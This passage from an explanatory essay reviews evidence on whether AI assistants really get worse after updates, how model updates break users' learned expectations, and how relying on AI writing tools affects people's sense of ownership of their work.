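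Averages may also have hidden a severe problem for some users. The bug affected only sessions that users had left idle and then resumed. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote that he probably spent more time in such sessions than in new ones and had 11 of them open at the time. Suppose the bug affected a tenth of all work and cut reliability there from 90 to 60 per cent. Overall reliability would fall only to 87 per cent, but someone who worked entirely in resumed sessions could detect the decline after about 29 tasks. That user might be right that the tool had become much worse, even though an equally careful user saw no change.

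Some users still distrusted Anthropic after it explained the faults in Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes people who said they had cancelled subscriptions or felt "gaslit" by earlier suggestions that nothing was wrong. One wrote, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved." Others suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save computing power. The company said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. It also said it never intentionally degrades its models.

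Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at another AI company, complained that the response made people "start questioning the quality of your own work". A user who notices a decline but is told that nothing has changed has to decide whether to doubt the provider or their own judgement. When the provider later confirms the fault, the user may trust their own judgement more and the provider less, even if the product is now as reliable as before.

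The measurements in Nolan's article vary widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Veracode, another security company, found that the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of test tasks, compared with 51 and 50 per cent for two earlier models. Differences that small are poor evidence of a decline, because a tester would need about 39,000 tasks for each model to establish a one-point difference near 50 per cent. Veracode also compared models with one another, whereas the faults came from the software around them.

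### An impression of decline without a measurement

In autumn 2026 the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. More than 1,200 people voted, according to Walker (2026) in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Among those who used Gemini, just under 65 per cent said it had got worse, just under 20 per cent said it had not, and about 15 per cent were unsure. Nobody measured Gemini's performance for the poll. One reader estimated that responses had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five".

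The poll is weak evidence about Gemini's reliability. Readers chose whether to vote, and *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), the article that invited them to, described Walker's experience of the assistant as "horrendous". The poll probably did not offer the option of saying that Gemini had improved, since the reported answers add up to about 100 per cent without it.

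Some respondents may still have experienced a real decline. On 9 October, Google withdrew its stronger Pro models from subscribers to its cheapest paid plan and stopped giving free users access to its newer models (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*). Google had also launched a new flagship model, Gemini 4, on 30 September. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) describes how the company defended the model's performance against early reports that it struggled in practice. Someone who answered "worse" in the poll could have been describing a weaker model, a new model that suited their tasks less well, or the same model judged more harshly.

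There is strong evidence that people come to judge the same model more harshly. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can choose the better answer, call a tie or say both are bad, and learn the models' names only afterwards. The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed.

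Voters became harder to satisfy over time but did not change their minds about which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But in 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

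Individual voters' verdicts became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of new voters doesn't fully explain the trend. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people. The data included only labels for the questions, such as language and difficulty, and not their text, so people might have been asking harder questions in ways the labels missed.

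This result supports the expectation view, but users' expectations can also rise because other products improve, even if they rarely use the one they are judging. The result also shows that people can fail to notice improvement. By August 2024, a typical model on the site would have been expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad 20.6 per cent of the time, up from 19.4 per cent at the start.

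The votes are more than two years old and do not show how much rising standards could explain the Gemini poll's results. Still, they mean that a provider cannot treat falling ratings alone as proof that its product has got worse.

### Records that would separate a decline from an impression

The programmer could keep a fixed set of her own past tasks, each with a test that shows whether the answer works, and rerun them every few weeks. Because the tasks stay the same and the tests determine what counts as a success, neither harder work nor her rising standards could explain a fall in the success rate.

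A user can detect a decline with fewer tasks if she runs the same ones before and after a change and compares the results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where two versions get different results. If both versions are equally good, the new one should succeed on about half of those tasks. Suppose that after a change, 12 per cent of her tasks go from success to failure and 2 per cent go the other way. She would need about 110 tasks to detect this 10-point decline, compared with 196 before and another 196 after if she used separate sets.

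A user who wants to check whether a system has changed needs to run each task several times, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same task. Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors can cause this even when users turn off the model's random choice of words. By combining several large sets of test questions, they could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 per cent, far smaller than most individual users could detect.

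Developers can also check for changes automatically. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 online model services for more than four months by requesting a single word from each every hour and recording the probabilities that the models gave to possible words. It concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive and estimates that this method costs about 14 cents a year. A shift in probabilities shows that something has changed, but not whether the answers are better or worse. The method would also have missed the Claude Code faults, because it monitors the direct connection to the models, which was unaffected.

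Alongside the fixed tasks, the programmer needs a record of her everyday use. For each task she would note the date, the model and product version, the settings, whether the session was new or resumed, and whether the result worked. She has to include successes as well as failures, or the record will cover only the times she was annoyed enough to write something down. A separate satisfaction rating would show whether her standards were changing.

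| Fixed tasks | Everyday tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More failures | More failures | The system has got worse |
| No change | More failures | Her work has got harder, or the fault affects a kind of use that the fixed tasks leave out |
| No change | No change, but lower ratings | Her standards have risen, or she dislikes the system's new manner |

A provider can also keep an old version unchanged and ask users to compare it with the current one without telling them which is which. Chen and colleagues tested a related correction, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month and subtracting that amount from each model's ratings. After the correction, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

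Both kinds of test work only if they cover the ways people use the product. The programmer's fixed tasks could have caught the second Claude Code fault only if one of them involved leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then returning to it.

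## Whether a more accurate update helps people who know the old version

When the programmer reruns her fixed tasks on a new version, it may succeed more often overall but fail at some tasks the old one did well. Whether the update helps her depends on which tasks she had been leaving to the assistant.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these mistakes, so she keeps accepting the system's predictions for elderly patients when she should now check them.

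Besides the system's overall success rate, the doctor has learned where it fails. An update that changes where it fails makes this knowledge wrong.

### What compatibility is worth to a user

An update is *locally compatible* with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the old version and it was right. It is *globally compatible* if it meets that standard for every user, whichever cases they trusted. Few updates meet the global standard completely, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes:

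C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In their experiment, accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and doing the task oneself earned nothing. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the user accepts exactly those, earning $3.20. The new version is right on 85 cases, but on only 72 of the old 80, so C is 0.90. If she still accepts the answers to the same 80 cases, she earns 72 × $0.04 − 8 × $0.16, or $1.60. The new version also gets 13 other cases right, but she earns nothing from them because she still does those herself.

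| Earnings per 100 cases | Old version | New version, C = 0.90 | New version, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who accepts every answer | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| User who accepts the 80 cases the old version got right | $3.20 | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| User who knows exactly where the current version fails | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The update helps a user who accepts all of the system's answers, but it halves the earnings of a user who had learned the old version's weaknesses. Once the second user learned the new version's weaknesses, she would earn 20 cents more per 100 cases than she did before the update. Until then, she loses $1.60 per 100 cases, and recovering each $1.60 takes 800 cases after she has relearned.

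She may also come to believe that the system has got worse, even if she learns without bias from the outcomes she sees. The answers she accepts used to be right every time and are now right 90 per cent of the time, although overall accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent. Outside an experiment, she might never find out about the 13 new successes. Such a loss of trust might explain some complaints about new models, including part of the anger over GPT-4o.

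### The experiment with a changing assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a web game in which paid online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and non-defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers could not get better at sorting. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. In each round, they either accepted Marvin's answer or took a perfect one and earned nothing.

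The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent in one of three ways:

- He still failed on the same kind of object, but less often.
- His failures shrank to part of the old area, such as small blue squares. This update was compatible.
- His failures moved to objects he had previously got right. This update was incompatible.

Compatible updates raised the team's score. After the incompatible update, teams scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance dropped at the update, then settled as workers learned the new pattern.

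Anyone who knows the old failures perfectly is certain to do worse at first, because every new error falls on an answer she accepts. The experiment is further evidence that people do learn such patterns and need time to replace them, but it provides less evidence about the long run. With the figures in the worked example, a worker who relied on old habits for more than about 8 of the last 75 rounds would earn less than without the update, whereas someone with thousands of cases ahead could still gain from it. The heavy penalty for wrong answers also increased the loss. If the penalty had been 4 cents instead of 16, the user with old habits would have earned $2.56 per 100 cases.

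### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Developers usually train a new version to be as accurate as possible, without regard to what the old one got right. To measure how compatible such updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The first classifier learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second performed better in all six comparisons, but C, the share of cases the first got right that the second also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Both extremes came from the hospital task, with different kinds of classifier, so the kind of classifier can matter as much as the task. A classifier trained on 200 examples probably gets some cases right by luck, so commercial updates may be more compatible than these.

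Their remedy changes what the training process penalises. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With λ at 0, this is ordinary training. With λ at 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as any other mistake. Raising λ makes the update more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. High compatibility can reduce accuracy considerably, because the new model can differ less from the old one. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's confidence, but this worked less well on all three tasks because the old model's confidence was unreliable.

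### Right answers that newer language models lose

Updated language models also get some questions wrong that their older versions got right, even when they improve overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives four of its results.

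| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +6.1 | 19.8% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice knowledge | +14.2 | 24.7% | 0.75 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% | 0.45 |

The Mistral figure is extreme partly because the old version had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems, so it had few right answers to lose. However, the Gemma update brought a large gain in accuracy, and the new version still failed some problems that the old one had solved.

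Users could not reliably have guessed which answers they would lose. On multiple-choice questions, the losses were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, but on one of the two programming tests, the old model's confidence was almost useless for predicting losses.

Sheng and Lu made each model always choose its most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness that users normally see. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured that randomness by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, with the same settings. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate differed between versions by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the results between versions, this procedure found no changes.

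GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a test of following precise instructions. It was reliably better on 11.3 per cent of the tasks and reliably worse on 8.3 per cent. In every comparison of two versions on a benchmark, performance got reliably better on some tasks and reliably worse on others. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent results, so both percentages are probably lower for routine requests.

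Chance can also lower the score C even when the model has not changed. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, running it twice gives a C of about 0.80, as if it had lost a fifth of its right answers. If it always succeeds on the same 80 per cent of tasks, C is 1. Only in the second case could users have learned which answers to accept. In the first, they have no such knowledge to lose, so a more accurate update helps them.

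The harm therefore depends on how predictable the old failures were. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's failures more easily when few features defined them and there were no exceptions. A language model's failures rarely follow such simple rules. The programmer may know that her assistant handles database queries well and often gets time zones wrong, but she is unlikely to have a rule that covers every request.

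A user's mental picture of the assistant may not be stable either. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports that long-term users of language models switched between several pictures of the same tool, even within one interview. One participant called the model a calculator when justifying its use in research, because treating it as a collaborator would have broken academic norms. This counts against the assumption that users steadily refine a single picture of the system. It does not rule out the 2019 mechanism, because a user can change how she describes a tool and still remember which tasks it gets wrong.

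### Prompts, formats and answers that are neither right nor wrong

Users of language models also learn how to word their prompts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results are relevant. It used two prompts and kept each the same while changing the model. Qwen 3.0 misjudged 22.6 per cent of the results that Qwen 2.5 had judged correctly. In nearly all model families, one prompt led to a much higher rate of these new errors than the other. Two people who use the same model for the same job but word their prompts differently could therefore experience the same update quite differently.

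What counts as a failure also varies between users. Xu and Wu found that instruction following fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by 0.04 points under looser scoring, which ignores small differences of format. A program that expects an exact format would break on replies that a person might read without noticing anything wrong. In the 2019 terminology, the update could be locally compatible for the reader but incompatible for the program's owner.

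Summaries and other free text may have no single right answer to preserve. For these, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, suggest scoring each output by its similarity to a reference text, then measuring how many outputs score lower after the update and by how much. They also argue that a changed mistake can matter, because a user who has learned to correct one recurring error has to start again if the new version makes a different one. C misses this because it leaves out cases that both versions get wrong.

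### Remedies that researchers have tested

Echterhoff and colleagues also adapted retraining to language models. They trained a small add-on for the new model, using the new model as a guide where the add-on already predicted the right word and the old model where the add-on did not. This cut the number of newly wrong answers by up to 40 per cent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. These models are old and small, and the tests used benchmarks and did not involve users. Retraining also can't prevent problems caused by new settings or instructions around an unchanged model, as in the Claude Code faults.

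Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 per cent of requests in three cases. When they selected requests using signals that compared the two versions, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. Using the old model can restore correct answers that the update lost, but it also discards answers that only the new model gets right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so even the 1.8-point gain may not recur.

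The best test with people compares ways of showing them a change. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, analysed data from 280 people who trained a simple program to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. Participants corrected its moves in five rounds, and each round produced an updated version that might be better or worse. One group was only told about the update and had to accept it. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them.

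Whether seeing both versions helped depended on the grid used to show them. When an update had made the program worse overall, people who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose the better one 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who watched them on the grid where the versions' scores differed most. The second group also ended with better programs, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for people who saw a random grid and 8.11 for those who received only a notice. The notice-only group could not refuse a bad update, so its score is not a fair test of notices.

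A chatbot provider could copy the method by showing a user pairs of answers to her own past requests, but choosing the pairs would be harder. Solomon and colleagues could calculate every version's score on every grid, whereas a provider seldom knows which of two answers a user would find more useful. The provider also has an interest in showing pairs that make its new model look good.

### Remedies that remain proposals

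Release notes are the most obvious remedy, and design guidelines recommend telling users when a system's abilities change. Bansal and colleagues doubt that explanation is enough. Developers may update too often for busy experts to keep relearning the system, and a single update can change where it fails in many cases at once, often in ways that can't be summarised in terms a person can use. If a note said only that a model was "better at coding", the programmer would not know which of her habits to drop.

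Users seem to need to be told when a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to old portraits with one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random for each of eight searches. Participants said the model had changed 57 per cent of the time when it had, and 62 per cent of the time when it had not. Each search usually involved a new portrait, which made the comparison difficult. Participants could still sense better results, since they rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using.

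The same team studied Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in historical photographs. In April 2023, the site added a newer model and let users switch between it and the old one. Ten active users kept diaries for two weeks. A live service can therefore offer both versions, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether having the choice improved people's work or their trust.

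A provider that restores an old model after complaints may disrupt users who have already adapted to its successor. In the study of relevance judgements, under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the judgements Llama 3 had got right, but moving back lost 21.8 per cent of those Llama 3.1 had got right.

Longer notice would give people time to test their work before the old version disappears. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications coped when providers withdrew models. After a shutdown, coders found breakage in 63 per cent of moves from Anthropic's models, 29 per cent from Google's and 19 per cent from OpenAI's. Breakage was more common the less notice a company gave, but three companies are too few to establish that notice made the difference. Some failures were invisible to the people using the applications, such as a breed-identification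 feature that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Developers can use the notice period to fix their prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running test tasks on the new model and rewriting the prompts that fail until every test passes, then checking the everyday workload. At the company Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months, and the time fell to a couple of weeks with this procedure. Practice may explain some of the reduction, since the report compares one team's earlier and later efforts.

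A provider can limit how many people a bad update reaches by giving the new version to a small share of users first. This gradual rollout does not help those users relearn where the system fails, and a provider that watches only average results could miss a serious loss for a few of them. Assigning versions request by request could make matters worse, because users would face two patterns of failure without knowing which applied. Keeping each person on one version, and telling them which it is, would at least give them a stable pattern to learn.

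## How perceived quality affects reliance and the feeling that the work is one's own

A programmer who has learned where a new version of an AI system succeeds can leave more of her work to it. She then writes less of the code, makes fewer of the decisions, and may lose psychological ownership, the feeling that the program is hers. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) cites research on human co-authors suggesting that people who lose too much of this feeling may avoid writing together again.

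### The three routes to ownership

Psychologists first studied the feeling of ownership among employees and consumers. *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024) describes three routes to that feeling: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it. A programmer controls her program when she decides what it does and can change it. She knows it intimately when she can explain why each part is there, and she invests herself in it by giving it time, effort and ideas.

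Delegation can weaken all three routes to a sense of ownership. If a user asks for a whole feature in one sentence and accepts the code after a glance, she has made few decisions, does not know how the code works, and has spent about a minute on it. Good output gives her a reason to delegate like this, but it may also make her prouder of the finished program. Her sense of ownership will fall only if contributing less reduces it by more than pride in the result increases it.

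Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, tested whether using AI weakens what makes people feel that work is their own. They had 138 people complete a writing task either on their own or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant reported less control over the text, less investment in it and less knowledge of it, and felt that it matched their sense of themselves less well. They also felt less ownership and less responsibility, and the drop in ownership statistically accounted for all of the drop in responsibility.

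The experiment gives causal evidence that using AI changed these feelings. The links among the feelings are correlations, because the researchers did not vary control, knowledge or investment separately. The experiment also compared using AI with not using it, so it does not show what happens when an assistant gets better.

### Whether better suggestions lead people to hand over more

People tend to delegate more to a system they believe is accurate, as Biswas and colleagues found with grammar, travel and picture tasks. In writing, what people want to keep for themselves also depends on the kind of text. According to *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), writers see ideas and planning as their main contribution when the text is meant to explain something, but want more control over drafting and revising when style and voice matter most.

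The closest experimental test of how reliance affects the feeling of ownership is *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed emails from 738 people who asked an imaginary manager for a promotion. One group wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as they typed, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style.

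The confident assistant wrote an average of 55 per cent of the text in its users' emails, compared with 45 per cent for the hesitant one. About 43 per cent of the confident assistant's users felt strongly that the message was theirs, compared with about 55 per cent of the hesitant assistant's users. The researchers assigned the style at random, so it caused both differences. One explanation is that confident wording suits a request for promotion, so people accepted more of it and then felt less ownership. But participants did not rate the quality of the suggestions, and among people who relied on the AI equally, those with the confident assistant still felt less control and ownership.

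Relying on the AI also seems to reduce users' sense of control and ownership more when they feel it suits them less. Kadoma and colleagues combined control and ownership into one score from 1 to 5, and asked participants whether the assistant seemed made for people like them and sounded like them. For women and non-binary participants who felt it suited them least, the predicted score was 2.8 points lower when the AI wrote everything than when it wrote nothing. For those who felt it suited them best, the predicted difference was only 0.1 points, and the figures for men were similar. This analysis was exploratory and correlational, and people who were pleased with their email may have rated everything higher.

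Reliance can also rise without a clear difference in perceived performance. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), one group used an assistant that personalised its writing help with passages they had highlighted while reading. This group scored higher than the other on a measure of reliance (0.92 vs 0.71) and gave lower average ownership ratings (3.7 vs 4.8), but the groups' ratings of the AI's performance did not differ significantly. People may therefore hand over more work because a tool makes doing so easier, even if they do not think the output is better.

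### How much the user contributes

Joshi and Vogel tested the effect of users' own contribution more directly. In their first experiment, 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as boy, boat and cat. Each person wrote one story alone and three with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, using prompts of different lengths. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt ownership of each story, responsibility for it, and a personal and emotional connection to it. A second experiment tested longer prompts with 34 other people.

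| How people produced the story | Average ownership, first experiment | Average ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word prompt | 1.80 | Not tested |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | Not tested | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | Not tested | 4.54 |
| Wrote the story alone | 6.29 | 6.19 |

The researchers set the prompt lengths, so the first experiment shows that making people write longer prompts raised their sense of ownership. A prompt as long as the story closed about 60 per cent of the gap in ownership between writing a three-word prompt and writing the story alone, and prompts longer than that made no further difference.

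Longer prompts took more effort and produced stories closer to what people had written, so either the effort or the similarity could explain the gain. The remaining gap may reflect participants' lack of control over the final wording. They could submit only one prompt per story and not revise the result, whereas most chatbot users can ask for changes or edit the text themselves.

In a later paper, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) let people choose how much to write but made short prompts tedious to submit. Depending on the version, users had to hold down a button for up to 60 seconds or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts reduced this requirement, and a prompt of 150 words removed it.

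In a study of 29 people, the median prompt was 15 words long with an ordinary button, 35 with a button they had to hold down, and 49 with a slider. Median ownership was 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button, 41 with the held button, and 48 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice with the task may explain some of the increase. People also found the held button and slider more frustrating. One participant felt slightly more connected to the story because "I sort of had to work for it", which suggests that even pointless effort may help a little.

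Thirty other people used the same controls and also saw AI-generated questions suggesting details they could add to their prompts. With the held button and the slider, their median prompts were about 150 words, but they did not report significantly more ownership than the first group. Joshi and Vogel suggest that mental effort may matter more than length. The evidence is weak because they recruited the two groups separately and both were small. With the held button, median ownership was 18 points higher in the group that saw suggestions, so the study may have missed a real gain.

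People's sense of ownership also depends on when they use AI. In *From Planning To Revision*, 253 people wrote short essays, some without AI and others with its help in planning, drafting or revising. Help at any stage reduced ownership, but planning help reduced it only slightly and drafting help reduced it most. Ownership fell further when the AI supplied more of the text and ideas.

Writing their own plan only partly protected participants' sense of ownership. The AI contributed significantly more of the ideas when it wrote a draft from a participant's outline than when it only helped with planning. The programmer may therefore keep more ownership if she discusses a design with her assistant and writes the code herself than if she writes the design and hands over the coding.

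Interviews in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for people who write supportive messages in online mental health communities, suggest that whether the person or the AI writes first also affects how much the work feels like the person's own. One participant who wrote a reply and then used the AI to strengthen it described the result as about half their own effort. Two others felt they were just cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write first and have the AI refine it.

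People may rely on an AI tool even when using it makes the work feel less their own. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership when ChatGPT was the main writer than when they were. According to Joshi and Vogel, participants in that study were still willing to give up some of their pay to have AI help.

### Whether quality itself changes ownership

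In *From Planning To Revision*, larger contributions from the AI improved the essays but reduced their writers' sense of ownership. This does not show that better quality reduced ownership, because the AI's contribution affected both quality and ownership.

Other evidence on how quality affects ownership is mixed. Joshi and Vogel cite a study of Metaphoria, a tool that suggests metaphors to poets, whose users felt less ownership, especially when "the suggestions were particularly good". Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) said they felt less ownership when they were not proud of the finished text, so better output might sometimes increase ownership. But pride depends on more than quality. In the 2024 comparison of writing roles, people took less pride in their essays when ChatGPT had mainly written them.

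Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, varied an AI's competence. Fifty people watched four videos of a team meeting in which the leader worked with an AI called TAI. Across the videos, TAI gave either useful or poor advice, and either waited to be asked or spoke up uninvited. Half the participants imagined themselves as the leader, and half judged the leader from a team member's perspective. Both groups rated the leader's accountability, defined as a sense of duty and responsibility, from 1 to 7.

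| Viewpoint and AI behaviour | Accountability with the less competent AI | Accountability with the more competent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, AI waits to be asked | 5.41 | 5.72 |
| Leader, AI speaks up uninvited | 5.45 | 4.53 |
| Team member, AI waits to be asked | 5.92 | 5.37 |
| Team member, AI speaks up uninvited | 6.00 | 4.16 |

Overall, accountability ratings averaged 5.7 with the less competent AI and 4.9 with the more competent one. Most of that difference came from the videos where the AI spoke up uninvited. When the AI waited to be asked, people who imagined themselves as the leader rated accountability slightly higher with the competent AI. Competence also raised ratings of the leader's confidence in doing the job, another part of the questionnaire's measure of ownership.

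This pattern fits the control route. A competent AI that waits to be asked leaves the leader in charge, but in the other video the competent AI finished the leader's sentences and supplied the decisions. The less competent AI needed correcting, which gave the leader something to do, and some participants described the leader as "educating" it.

In the experiment, the videos changed people's judgements, but each combination of competence and initiative appeared in only one scripted scene, so other details of a scene could have affected the ratings. Participants also did no work with the AI, so the study cannot show whether people would rely more on a competent assistant or how they would feel about work they had produced with it.

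### Ownership after three weeks of use

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 computer-science researchers who used a GPT-4 tool in ten sessions over three weeks. In each session, participants wrote the opening tweet of a thread explaining a technical topic to the public. The tool led them through seven steps, from everyday examples to a finished tweet. At each step they could choose, edit or regenerate its suggestions, or rewrite the instructions it gave to the model.

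Eleven of the 12 users said they came to understand the tool fully, after 4.27 sessions on average. Long and colleagues compared the sessions before and after that point. Users' average sense of ownership rose from 4.28 to 5.21 out of 7, their ratings of the tool's usefulness from 5.47 to 6.32, and their ratings of their own performance from 5.15 to 6.19. So perceived quality and ownership rose together, at least on average.

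The final interviews were less uniform.

| Number of users | Involvement over time | Ownership over time | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Increased | Increased | They understood the tool better, read its output more closely and edited more |
| 2 | Decreased | Stayed high | They found the tool reliable but still chose and guided its output |
| 4 | Decreased | Decreased | They found the tool reliable and mainly reviewed what it produced |
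| 2 | No change over time | No change over time | They did more when the tool handled a topic badly |

The four users whose ownership fell fit the predicted tension. Two of them said they trusted the tool more over time, and one had become "more like a human reviewer". Two other users also did less work because they found the tool reliable, but they kept their sense of ownership by continuing to make the choices. The last two users felt more ownership when they edited more. One of them said he became more involved only when the tool failed on his topic, so poor output could increase his sense of ownership.

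The interviews are hard to reconcile with the average ratings. If all users were weighted equally and only the first four felt more ownership, their ratings would have had to rise by about 2.8 points each to produce the average increase, and by even more to offset the four users whose sense of ownership fell. The rating question may explain part of the mismatch, because it covered personal style, effort and creativity as well as ownership.

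The way the researchers divided the sessions may also have affected the result. One user never fully understood the tool, and they counted all ten of his sessions as "before". Low ownership ratings from him would have made the later average look better by comparison, and high ratings would have made it look worse.

The study had no comparison group, so participants' sense of ownership may have risen because they got better at writing these tweets, with or without AI. It shows that a stronger sense of ownership can accompany greater familiarity, but not that the tool or its quality caused the increase. The model was also from 2023, and users of a more capable one might have less reason to edit its output.

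### Trust in an AI that users trained themselves

People can also feel ownership of the AI system itself, which may affect how much they trust it. Dalangin and colleagues asked up to 370 people to train an AI to play Tetris. Participants watched its moves and pressed a key to encourage or discourage each one, for up to 20 minutes. They trained one AI on the usual game and another on a harder version in which the blocks had to form columns.

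The researchers measured the gain in trust by subtracting each person's trust in AI generally from their trust in the AI they had trained. This gain was larger among people who were more satisfied with their AI's performance, with a correlation of 0.50 in the ordinary game and 0.66 in the harder one. It was not significantly related to a measure of the AI's actual performance, its score when the researchers later tested it on 1,000 blocks.

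This may be because participants saw only a limited amount of play before they rated the AI. It may also be because the researchers designed most of the program in advance to limit how far training could change its performance. Small differences in performance between the AIs would make any link with trust harder to find.

To estimate ownership, Dalangin and colleagues asked whether people would choose their own AI or one that someone else had already trained. In the ordinary game, trust had risen by 1.24 points among those who chose their own AI and by 0.53 points among those who preferred the pre-trained one. In the harder game, trust had risen by 0.70 points in the first group and fallen by 0.41 points in the second. Both groups had given similar amounts of feedback during training, and their AIs scored about equally well.

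The results do not show that training an AI increases trust, because every participant trained one. A participant who thought her AI played well might also trust it and choose it without feeling that it was hers. Still, the study suggests that feeling ownership of the work may differ from feeling ownership of the tool. The programmer may feel that her customised assistant is more her own even as she writes less of the code, and losing it could then be hard for her, as it was for some users of GPT-4o.

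### Feeling like an owner and signing as the author

People may present a text as their own without feeling that it is. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler and colleagues had people write postcards themselves, or edit or choose AI-written ones, and then sign them. According to Joshi and Vogel, participants did not feel ownership of the AI's text, but they did not name the AI as an author either. People were more willing to credit human ghostwriters than AI, according to a summary in *AnchoredAI* (2025).

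A signature is therefore a poor measure of psychological ownership. The programmer might submit the assistant's code under her own name because her employer expects it, she sees the assistant as a tool, or she wants the credit. If Rose and colleagues are right that losing ownership also reduces people's sense of responsibility, she might feel less responsible for that code than her signature suggests.

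### An experiment that would test the whole chain

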